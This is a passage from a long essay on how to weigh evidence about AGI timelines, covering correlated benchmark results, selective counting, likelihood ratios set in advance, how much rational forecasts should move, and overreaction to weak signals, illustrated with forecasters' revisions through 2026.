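| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.44 |

If measurements have a correlation ρ of 0.5 with each other, the second adds as much information as a third of an independent measurement, and the twentieth adds less than a two-hundredth. However many there are, they can never provide more information than 1/ρ independent measurements, which in this case is 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985) described such upper bounds as "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*.

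The same formula applies when people ask an AI the same question repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of an item by one language model were worth between one and two independent ratings. For the most self-consistent model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised that number from 1.116 to 1.123. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) recommends that people testing an AI add new problems instead of sampling more answers to existing ones. Someone collecting evidence about timelines should likewise look for a different kind of result.

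Results can also be dependent because a long timeline usually combines several beliefs about what is holding AI back. For the invented forecaster who was unsure whether AI's limit on long tasks applied everywhere or only where answers are hard to check, a famous proof provided 1.4 bits of evidence that AGI was near. But it also made the narrower limit much more likely. Further proofs would then be less surprising even if AGI were far off, so a second proof of the same kind would provide only 0.4 bits, and a third less than 0.3.

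### Why AI benchmarks rise together

When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table in which the model had the best score on 19 benchmarks. All 19 results had the same cause, the new model. Scores from different companies' models also share causes, because the companies buy similar chips, increase their computing power at the same time and copy one another's training methods. The tests are also alike, since most of them set self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, which are the tasks that companies can most easily train AI to do.

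Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for why so many scores rise together. One underlying ability may improve performance at everything, or developers may be paying to improve many unrelated abilities at once. The difference matters for timelines because a single ability should soon carry over to work that nobody has trained AI to do. But benchmark scores look much the same in both cases. Epoch AI found slight evidence for separate abilities in Claude's profile, which was strong on agentic tasks and weak on mathematics. About a year later, Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is consistent with either explanation.

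Scores on different benchmarks tend to move together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a mean correlation of 0.79 across 12 benchmarks. Four of the 12 were meant to represent paid professional work or the use of software tools, but they didn't form a distinct group statistically. A high score on one of these four therefore provides less independent evidence than the benchmark's name suggests.

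The formula should use the correlation between surprises, not between raw scores. Raw scores are correlated partly because newer models are better at almost everything, which people with short and long timelines both predicted. Using the raw correlations of 0.73 to 0.79 would therefore be too pessimistic, making 20 benchmarks worth only about 1.3 independent ones. Zhu came closer to measuring surprises by removing the part of each score that a model's release date could predict. The largest common factor then accounted for about 60% of the variation the benchmarks shared, down from 74.5%, so the remaining differences still mostly moved together. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) used another measure and found about seven independent directions of variation in 31 varied benchmarks. A few dozen benchmarks probably provide as much evidence as one to seven independent results.

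Correlation can also help if the two views disagree about the difference between two measurements. Suppose they make the same forecast for clean tasks but different forecasts for messy ones, and the forecast errors for the two kinds of task have a correlation of 0.8. Results on the clean tasks alone provide no evidence for either view, but they show how much of the surprise on messy tasks came from causes that affect both kinds. Accounting for those shared causes multiplies the expected evidence from the messy tasks by 1/(1 − 0.8²), or about 2.8. Comparing one new test of messy work with existing clean benchmarks could therefore provide more evidence than adding ten more clean ones.

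### Four results and a product of 65

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave four results higher probabilities than superforecasters did: about 2.3 times higher for the MATH score, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Olympiad gold. Multiplied together, these ratios give about 65, or six bits. The experts also expected advanced AI 14 years sooner, so the four results might seem to favour short timelines by 65:1.

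Multiplying the ratios treats the results as independent. On that assumption, the experts gave the four together one chance in 500, and the superforecasters gave them one in 32,000. But all four depended on how quickly language models would get better at reasoning, and neither group would have thought of them as separate coincidences. If AI could have won Olympiad gold only in a world where it also reached the other three scores, then the chance of all four is just the chance of the gold, and the combined ratio is 3.7. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective-number formula counts the four results as 1.6 and gives a ratio of about 5. (The formula is only a rough guide here, because these were probabilities of particular outcomes and not normal measurements.)

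The ratio also compares two groups of people, while a timeline forecast needs a comparison of early AGI with late AGI. One way to connect the two is to trust a group more after it forecasts well. The experts gave a 46% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and the superforecasters gave 20.5%. Someone who trusted the groups equally would start at 33%. Weighting the experts over the superforecasters by the full 65:1 would raise that estimate to just under 46%, a shift of only 0.75 bits, and a ratio of 3.7:1 would raise it to 41%, a shift of 0.46 bits. However well the experts did on the four questions, this person's estimate would never exceed the experts' 46%. Even these shifts assume that skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting AGI.

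Both groups may also be poor guides. A forecaster who had given each of the four results a 60% chance would have beaten the experts by 65:1, just as the experts beat the superforecasters. That forecaster could have held any AGI timeline, including one as long as Erdil's.

In Epoch AI's survey about 2025, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Benchmark results can therefore give some evidence about which group has the more accurate view of AI. Some of the survey's median forecasts were too high, though Epoch AI's author thought forecasters as a whole had little reason to change their views because of this.

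### Which results get counted

The four AI questions were a small part of the tournament, and a test of whether experts foresee technological progress better should also count the questions on hydrogen and carbon capture, where the experts did worse. Open Philanthropy found something similar when it checked whether forecasts on the site Metaculus had underestimated AI progress. It saw no sign of bias across all the questions in a set of AI tournaments, but the results changed when it looked at each category separately, so a critic or an enthusiast could have picked a category that supported their view.

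People notice AI's successes more than its failures, and this alone can make evidence for one view look like evidence for the other. Suppose each success favours short timelines by 1.2:1 and each failure favours long timelines by the same amount. If 18 of 40 independent results are successes, the full record favours long timelines by 1.2⁴, or about 2:1. Someone who remembers only the successes will calculate 1.2¹⁸, or about 27:1 in favour of short timelines.

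Failures are easy to miss because they often go unannounced. A company will announce that its AI has passed a test, but nobody announces another month without an AI that learns on the job. If an event was 90% likely on the short view and 75% likely on the long one, one failure cancels the evidence from five successes. People can also underestimate progress by missing successes. Someone who saw only the benchmark half of Cotra's forecasts for 2025, which Cotra scored in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, would have concluded that AI had moved more slowly than expected. The revenue forecast alone would have suggested the opposite.

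The choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. Tests attract attention when the best models do badly on them. Developers then work on those tests, and people stop using the ones that AI has mastered. A paper that Zhu cites found that nearly half of 60 benchmarks already barely distinguished between leading models. If researchers tend to choose tests that AI is about to pass, a pass might have a 95% chance on the short view and a 90% chance on the long one, which would make it less than a tenth of a bit of evidence for the short view.

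People can also count one event several times as news of it spreads. A strong new model might raise 19 benchmark scores, lead a well-known researcher to shorten their timeline, and move a prediction market. Someone who updates on the scores, then on the researcher's opinion, then on the market has updated on one model three times. Other people's opinions add evidence only to the extent that they rest on something the reader hasn't already counted.

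### Fixing the probabilities in advance

A forecaster can avoid most of these errors by doing the difficult part before the results come in:

1. Choose a period, such as one year, and list everything that will count, including events that may fail to happen.
2. Group the items by cause, so that all the benchmarks one new model is likely to raise go together.
3. For each group, decide what would count as faster or slower than expected, and write down the probability of each outcome on both views.
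4. For every group after the first, give the probabilities that would apply once the earlier groups' results are known.
5. At the end of the period, score every group and multiply one ratio per group.

The fourth step accounts for dependence between results without estimating a correlation. The chance that two results both occur is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first, so the ratios can be multiplied if each one takes the earlier results into account. The table below gives an invented example for one year, with the short view's probability first in each cell.

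| Group | Faster than expected | As expected | Slower than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a computer can check | 30%, 20% | 50%, 50% | 20%, 30% |
| Revenue, if those tasks went fast | 50%, 45% | 35%, 35% | 15%, 20% |
| Messy work, if both went fast | 40%, 15% | 40%, 40% | 20%, 45% |

If all three groups advance quickly, the combined ratio is 1.5 × 1.1 × 2.7, or about 4.4:1 for the short view. If the first two advance quickly but messy work advances slowly, the combined ratio is about 1.3:1 for the long view, even though AI will have broken many records that year. Revenue adds very little evidence because people who hold either view expect customers to pay for better AI.

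Newman's list of indicators had groups like these but no probabilities, so readers could argue afterwards about how much weight each indicator deserved. Ajeya Cotra did give numerical forecasts for 2026, and her median forecast for the time horizon was somewhat above the trend since 2019 because recent progress might have been faster. To use such a forecast as evidence about AGI timelines, a forecaster would need two versions, one assuming AGI comes early and one assuming it comes late.

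Forecasters can stop, continue or add new questions at any time, and can let earlier results influence what they look at next, as long as they set each ratio's probabilities before seeing its result. Choosing the probabilities afterwards spoils the calculation.

The procedure has its own weaknesses. Conditional probabilities are hard to judge, and in the 2023 study of AI risk some of them changed by half when people spent longer on the question. The list may also leave out important events. Few people in early 2025 would have thought to include an outside group's measurement of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. When an important event wasn't on the list, it helps to ask what other events would have seemed equally important, and whether any of them would have supported the opposite view.

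### The record by late 2026

After allowing for all this, the evidence of 2026 still favours shorter timelines. The most thorough published attempt to add it up came in July from Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He listed five reasons to expect AGI sooner:

- Useful agents had arrived about a year before he might have guessed.
- AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost anyone expected.
- Anthropic reported that AI was substantially speeding up its work.
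- Claude Mythos had put AI about three months ahead of its previous trend.
- Long chains of reasoning were costing less than he had believed.

METR's time horizons had grown as he expected, and he was unsure how to interpret a new mathematical result. AI's continued trouble with messy work was a reason to expect AGI later. Overall, he shortened his timeline by about a year.

The five reasons overlap a good deal. Programmers' enthusiasm for agents explains much of the revenue and much of the change at Anthropic, where Claude was writing 80% of the new code. Wiblin thought that switching to Mythos probably explained most of Anthropic's recent gains on difficult programming tasks. In his point about costs, he was correcting his January argument that AI's gains were becoming too expensive to be useful. Redwood Research had since found that AI's costs stayed at about 3% of a person's as tasks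 got longer. Correcting a mistake like this is a good reason to shorten a timeline, but only to what it would have been without the mistake. Wiblin didn't multiply the five together, and a net change of one year is modest enough to allow for the overlap.

Wiblin's evidence on messy work was mixed. In a simulated vending-machine business, leading models made about $10,000, up from $1,000 a year earlier, though the test's designers thought a good human player could make over $60,000. A real café in Stockholm with an AI manager stayed open and served coffee, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Wiblin regretted that no test could show whether the gap between AI performance on clean and messy work was growing or shrinking, which would be the most useful comparison.

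Two items on his list looked different by the end of November. He had been a little surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics, but then the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared. He had also thought that progress at Anthropic had returned to its old pace after Mythos, but METR later estimated that it was about twice as fast as before. Both changes favour a shorter timeline than he had in July.

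Christiano summed up the record by treating all of AI progress as one observation. Wiblin quotes a statement from March in which Christiano put the world at around the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines, meaning he had given progress this fast about a one in ten chance. Such progress could favour a rival forecast over his by at most 10:1, or 3.3 bits, and only if that forecast had given it a probability of 1. He concluded that AI might transform the world within one to four years, and that there were no longer strong quantitative signs against this. This is a real change, but it mostly removes an argument for long timelines.

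In May, an essay called *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* went further, arguing that cautious people should now give more weight to trends in benchmarks and revenue than to surveys in which experts expect AI to have a modest economic effect. On this view, anyone with a very long timeline has to explain why revenue growth will slow dramatically. Yarrow Bouchard replied that the same growth could come from an investment bubble, or from AI that is useful but narrow. The bubble is the weaker explanation, because customers were paying for AI they used. Narrow but valuable AI is harder to rule out, and it makes high revenue fairly likely even if AGI is decades away. Bouchard also noted that Anthropic's revenue had grown 300-fold in three years, and that six more years at that rate would take it to 24 times the size of the present world economy. The trend has to slow at some point, so what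 matters is how large revenue is when it does. Another commenter thought that $1 trillion to $3 trillion a year, still growing strongly, would be fairly strong evidence.

How far the whole record should change someone's view depends on why they had a long timeline, as it did with the Riemann proof alone. Someone who expected AI to stall at short programming tasks has been wrong about coding, mathematics and the automation of AI research. Even after grouping those results by cause, three bits of evidence seems a reasonable total, enough to raise the probability they give the short view from 10% to nearly 50%. Someone who expected all of that, but thought AI would struggle with messy work or learning on the job, has seen little contrary evidence. The slow progress of AI shopkeepers may roughly cancel what they learned from everything else, so if they also started at 10%, they should stay close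 to it.

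## How fast a timeline forecast should move

Weighing evidence between two rival views requires judging how probable each result was under each view, and people can dispute every one of those judgments. But we can find some mistakes without likelihood ratios, by looking at how a person's forecasts move over time.

### Today's forecast is an average of tomorrow's

A consistent forecaster's probability for an event is the average of what it might become after the next observation, *E*:

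p = P(E) × p(if E) + P(not E) × p(if not E)

Forecasters can expect new evidence to change their forecasts, but if they expect it to shorten or lengthen their timelines on average, they should make that change now.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, applied this rule to AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). In one of his examples, someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate today should be 42%. Carlsmith worries that many people in this position would say 10%, because a frightening AI that doesn't exist yet feels abstract, and then jump to 50% when they saw one. They already thought such a model likely, so they could have been more alarmed all along.

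Carlsmith had made this mistake himself. In 2021, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that anyone would develop sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%, which implies only an 8% risk if such AI exists. When he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more worried than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

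The argument works only for people who trust their future reactions. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but that is no reason to expect one. Carlsmith thinks whether to trust such reactions is a judgment call, but he tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more evidence.

The rule also limits how likely a large change is, as it did for the skeptics in the 2023 study of AI risk. The chance that a probability will grow *x*-fold is at most 1/*x*. Greenblatt nearly doubled his 15% probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, and a consistent forecaster could have thought beforehand that such a change was almost as likely as not.

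Forecasters can still know which way they will probably move. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 should expect, with 70% probability, to end up at zero. The less likely move, to 100%, is larger, so the expected change is zero. The more probable move can also be away from the outcome the forecaster expects. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace about people in a boat who think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill them. They put their risk of death at 8%. They will probably soon learn that there is a waterfall, which will raise their estimate to 10%, although they will still expect to survive. People who think AGI is likely and probably safe are in a similar position, and can expect to become slightly more worried before they become less worried.

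The rule doesn't apply to medians, which are what most forecasters publish. Suppose someone gives AGI a 6.7% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. Their median is ten years away now, and if AGI doesn't arrive this year, their median will still be ten years away next year. They can therefore be 93% sure that their median date will slip by a year. If it does, their probability of AGI within the original ten years will fall only from 50% to 46%, and the 7% chance that this probability will instead jump to 100% makes up for the fall. A forecaster's median can thus slip every year without the forecaster having made a mistake.

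### How much movement to expect

The rule about direction has a counterpart for size. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, measure the uncertainty in a probability *p* by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a consistent forecaster whose belief moves from *p* to *q*,

average of (q − p)² = average of [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)]

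The expected squared movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Because the average of *q* is *p*, both sides reduce to the average of *q*² minus *p*². The same holds over a series of steps if you add up the squared movements.

Someone about to watch two tosses of a fair coin gives two heads a 25% chance, so their initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, their belief drops to zero and stays there, for a squared movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, their belief rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total squared movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average squared movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

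A 30% forecast of AGI by the end of 2029 has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the question will be settled after 12 quarters, the squared quarterly changes in the forecast should add up to 0.21 on average, or 0.0175 a quarter. The square root of 0.0175 is about 0.13, so a typical quarterly change is 13 percentage points. A 30% forecast of AGI by 2045 has the same variance, but the next 12 quarters may resolve only a tenth of it, which makes the typical change about 4 points.

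| Share of the uncertainty settled in 12 quarters | Typical step each quarter | Typical total change after 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13 points | 46 points |
| Half | 9 points | 32 points |
| A tenth | 4 points | 14 points |
| A hundredth | 1 point | 5 points |

The total change over three years is much less than 12 times the quarterly step because some steps cancel others. From 30%, a change of 14 points in either direction corresponds to about one bit of evidence. Someone who expects about that much evidence over the next three years should therefore expect to revise their forecast regularly, by small amounts, and end not very far from where they started.

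These figures are averages over all possible outcomes, and one person's record can look very different. Suppose the only evidence about AGI by 2029 is whether it has arrived, and that it is equally likely to arrive in each remaining quarter. If AGI doesn't arrive by then, the forecast falls from 30% to zero in steps of two or three points, and the squared steps add up to less than 0.01. If it does, the forecast rises by at least 70 points in one quarter. Almost all of the 0.21 average comes from that rise, so most consistent forecasters in this situation would seem to move far too little.

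Augenblick and Rabin prove in a 2019 working paper that however little a single forecaster's probability moves, that alone is never enough to reject the idea that they are reasoning correctly. Too much movement can be enough, but it takes a lot. By one of the paper's formulas, a forecaster who started at 30% would have to swing by 30 percentage points 28 times before we could be certain that someone reasoning correctly had less than a 5% chance of moving that much.

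There is no limit on how far a forecast date should move unless we know how uncertain the forecaster is. The expected squared change in the mean date equals the expected fall in the variance of the forecaster's distribution. If that distribution has a standard deviation of ten years, and three years of evidence will remove a tenth of the variance, the mean date should typically move by about 11 months every quarter. People who publish revisions of a year or so may just have wide distributions.

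The test is more useful when the same people have answered many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 forecasters who gave probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, with an average of 55 events each. Their forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Those who revised too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half, so the habit seems to last. The forecasters were paid for taking part but not for accuracy, which may have made some careless.

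### Reading too much into weak evidence

Part of the explanation may be that people misjudge how strong evidence is. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) reports three experiments with 500 people each. In the first, a computer picked one of two decks of cards at random. One deck had more diamonds than spades, and the other had the reverse proportions. Participants saw the suit of a single card and gave the probability that it came from each deck. The larger suit made up between just over 50% and about 95% of a deck. Each deck held 337 or 1,665 cards, so participants could easily see which way to move their estimates but couldn't easily work out how far.

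Nearly all participants updated in the right direction. They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and the strongest as only about two-thirds as informative. They switched from overreacting to underreacting when the larger suit made up 64% of the deck, which is 0.83 bits of evidence. Psychologists had long thought people normally underreact in such tasks, but the comparable experiments in a major review of the field had never used a share below 60%.

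The results fit a simple formula:

perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

where *S* is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The table applies it to evidence of the sizes that have come up in disputes about AI.

| Likelihood ratio | True evidence | Evidence as participants would treat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.035:1 | 0.05 bits | 0.10 bits |
| 8:7 | 0.19 bits | 0.27 bits |
| 2:1 | 1 bit | 0.96 bits |
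| 4:1 | 2 bits | 1.6 bits |
| 16:1 | 4 bits | 2.8 bits |

Augenblick and colleagues suggest that when people know which way a piece of news points but are unsure how much it matters, they assume it matters a moderate amount, so they overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news. In line with this, the errors were larger among people who were new to the task or did worse on a test of careful reasoning.

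The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, where one deck was less likely than the other from the start. In the third, basketball fans estimated how a basket changed a team's chance of winning. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when one basket means little, and underreacted to those in the fourth.

Betting and financial markets behaved similarly, even though real money was at stake. Augenblick and colleagues analysed prices from about 260,000 sporting events and about 20 years of options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off. In the options market, they did so until about two weeks before the contracts expired, then moved by the right amount or too little.

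This evidence suggests that people tend to overreact to news about AGI timelines, because the news is mostly weak and the question is far from being resolved. Someone who starts at even odds and reads ten independent results over a year, each favouring a short timeline by 8:7, should finish at 79%. If they overreact to each result as much as the card players did, they will finish at 87%. A year of mildly disappointing results would push them too far the other way, so if they see both kinds of year, their forecast will swing back and forth more than it should.

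Reading the ten results together might produce the opposite error. Griffin and Tversky distinguished the strength of evidence, meaning how extreme it is, from its weight, meaning how statistically reliable it is. *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* (Nelson, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2001) summarises their idea as people paying too much attention to strength and too little to weight. For example, suppose a coin is biased 60% to 40% towards either heads or tails. Four heads in five tosses favours a bias towards heads by 3.4:1. 33 heads in 60 tosses looks less impressive, at only 55%, but favours it by 11:1. Augenblick and colleagues replicated the effect, finding that participants reacted less to three cards shown at once than to a single card carrying the same total evidence.

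In AI, a small change in the pace of progress across many unrelated kinds of work may be better evidence about when AGI will arrive than a famous proof, even though the proof is a more extreme result. Counting results is a poor way to weigh evidence, though, because related results add little to one another. Twenty benchmark scores from one new model are closer to one independent observation than to twenty.

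In *The inference-forecast gap in belief updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2026) found that people underreacted to signals when inferring a hidden state of the world, but overreacted to the same signals when revising a forecast of future outcomes. If this carries over to AI, someone who sees a new time-horizon measurement could change their mind too little about whether progress is accelerating and too much about the date of AGI. Forecasters might catch the error by answering both questions and checking that their answers are consistent.

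People who misjudge evidence also seek too much weak evidence and too little strong evidence. In an earlier version of the card study by Augenblick and colleagues, participants could buy up to three cards before guessing the deck. When the larger suit made up 52.5% or 55% of the deck, a card cost more than it was worth, but most people bought at least one. When it made up 73%, buying all three was the best choice, but 81% bought fewer. Forecasters would make a similar mistake if they followed every model release but did little to support a few expensive tests of messy work.

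### The forecasters who moved

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* compares the forecasts that 13 people, Metaculus and FutureSearch have made since 2023. In 2023 and 2024, most of those who revised their dates moved them earlier, although Besiroglu was an exception. In 2025, most moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Metaculus, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their date moved it earlier.

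The comparison is approximate because the forecasters define AGI differently, and some changed their definitions between forecasts. FutureSearch also rounded the forecasts to four points in time and had to guess some of the ranges.

A consistent forecaster whose steps are equally likely to go either way will reverse direction twice in a row a quarter of the time, so moving earlier, then later, then earlier again doesn't show that someone is being swept along by the news. The 13 people who moved together saw the same models and read one another's work, so they don't count as 13 separate cases. The sizes of the moves are also reasonable. Kokotajlo's median, for example, moved by no more than about two years at a time in this period, while his distribution stretches from 2027 to beyond 2050.

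Overreaction would also produce this pattern, and the published dates can't rule it out. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only when the squared movements in a set of forecasts add up to at least 3. If 13 people each moved a probability by about 4 points every quarter, reaching that total would take 33 years, or longer after accounting for the news they share.

The best defence of forecasters who changed their timelines is that much of what changed their minds wasn't new data. Bayes' rule assumes someone who has already worked out everything that follows from what they know, and no real forecaster has. Finding an error in a calculation is therefore a good reason to change a forecast, even without new evidence about AI. Lifland's move to later dates in 2025, for example, came largely from corrections to a model and from building a new one.

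Carlsmith similarly concludes that people whose old estimate was badly wrong should say "oops" and adopt the better one, however far it is from the old one. In Carlsmith's joking example, someone puts the probability that the next president will be a potato at one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. By the rule on large changes, they should have been almost certain never to make such a revision. But they had just made up the first number, and had never carefully forecast how their opinion might change.

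This defence can excuse almost any revision, so it needs some limits. Forecasters shouldn't expect the next correction to their model to move their date earlier or later on average. Suppose someone thinks there is a 70% chance that fixing a known flaw will move their average date two years later, and a 30% chance that it will move it one year earlier. They should add 1.1 years before fixing anything. Publishing how much of each revision came from changes to the model and how much from events, as the AI Futures Project has tried to do, also helps. Readers can then check whether the model changes keep moving the date in the same direction as the latest news.

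### The panellists who barely moved

The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, by contrast, seem to update too little. In nine eventful months, their average probability that AI would be at least a technology of the millennium by 2040 rose by only three points, from 32% to 35%. If evidence arrived at an even pace until the end of 2040, a typical change over nine months would be about ten points. But if these changes followed a bell curve, a forecaster would still move by three points or less nearly a quarter of the time.

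There are also good reasons to expect forecasts to move more slowly at first. Someone who thinks the effect of AI will depend on robots, regulation and how businesses reorganise has little reason to revise a forecast for 2040 because of one year's progress in coding agents. Most of the evidence they are waiting for will come in the 2030s. Some of these experts also revised their answers a lot, but a panel average hides this because upward and downward revisions offset each other.

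The less flattering explanation is inertia. People may give much the same answer as before because they remember it, or because eight minutes isn't long enough to reconsider it. One small revision can't distinguish the two explanations, but a series might. Forecasters who absorb news too slowly will still be catching up at the next survey, so their revisions will tend to continue in the same direction, unlike those of forecasters who have fully absorbed the news. Anyone who can predict how much the panel's estimate will keep rising on average has a better estimate than the panel's. The panel is planned to run for at least three years, which may be long enough to detect a strong tendency for revisions to continue in the same direction, but not a weak one.

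### Decisions that can't wait for the evidence

Carlsmith ends by imagining how people will look back on what they did in the years before AGI. They have to act before they know whether AI will turn out to be catastrophic, in which case they will wish they had done more with what they already knew, or the danger will turn out to be unreal, in which case they will regret the money and effort they spent on it.

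The value of waiting depends on how much a person expects to learn in the meantime and whether it could change what they do. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance by 2045 and could pay 25 for a safeguard that would prevent a loss of 100 if AGI comes by then. Buying it now makes sense because the expected loss is 30. If three years of evidence will resolve a tenth of their uncertainty, their forecast might end up at about 44% or about 16%, with equal probability. They would buy the safeguard at 44% and accept the risk at 16%. Waiting lowers the expected cost from 25 to about 20, provided that AGI doesn't arrive during those three years and the safeguard doesn't get more expensive. If the delay would push its price above about 34, they should buy it now.

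If the safeguard costs only 10, they would buy it whether their forecast is 16% or 44%. Waiting for three more years of AI news would not change their decision, and it would leave them unprotected in the meantime. Waiting would also leave them unprotected if the safeguard took ten years to build and the evidence became clear with only five years left.
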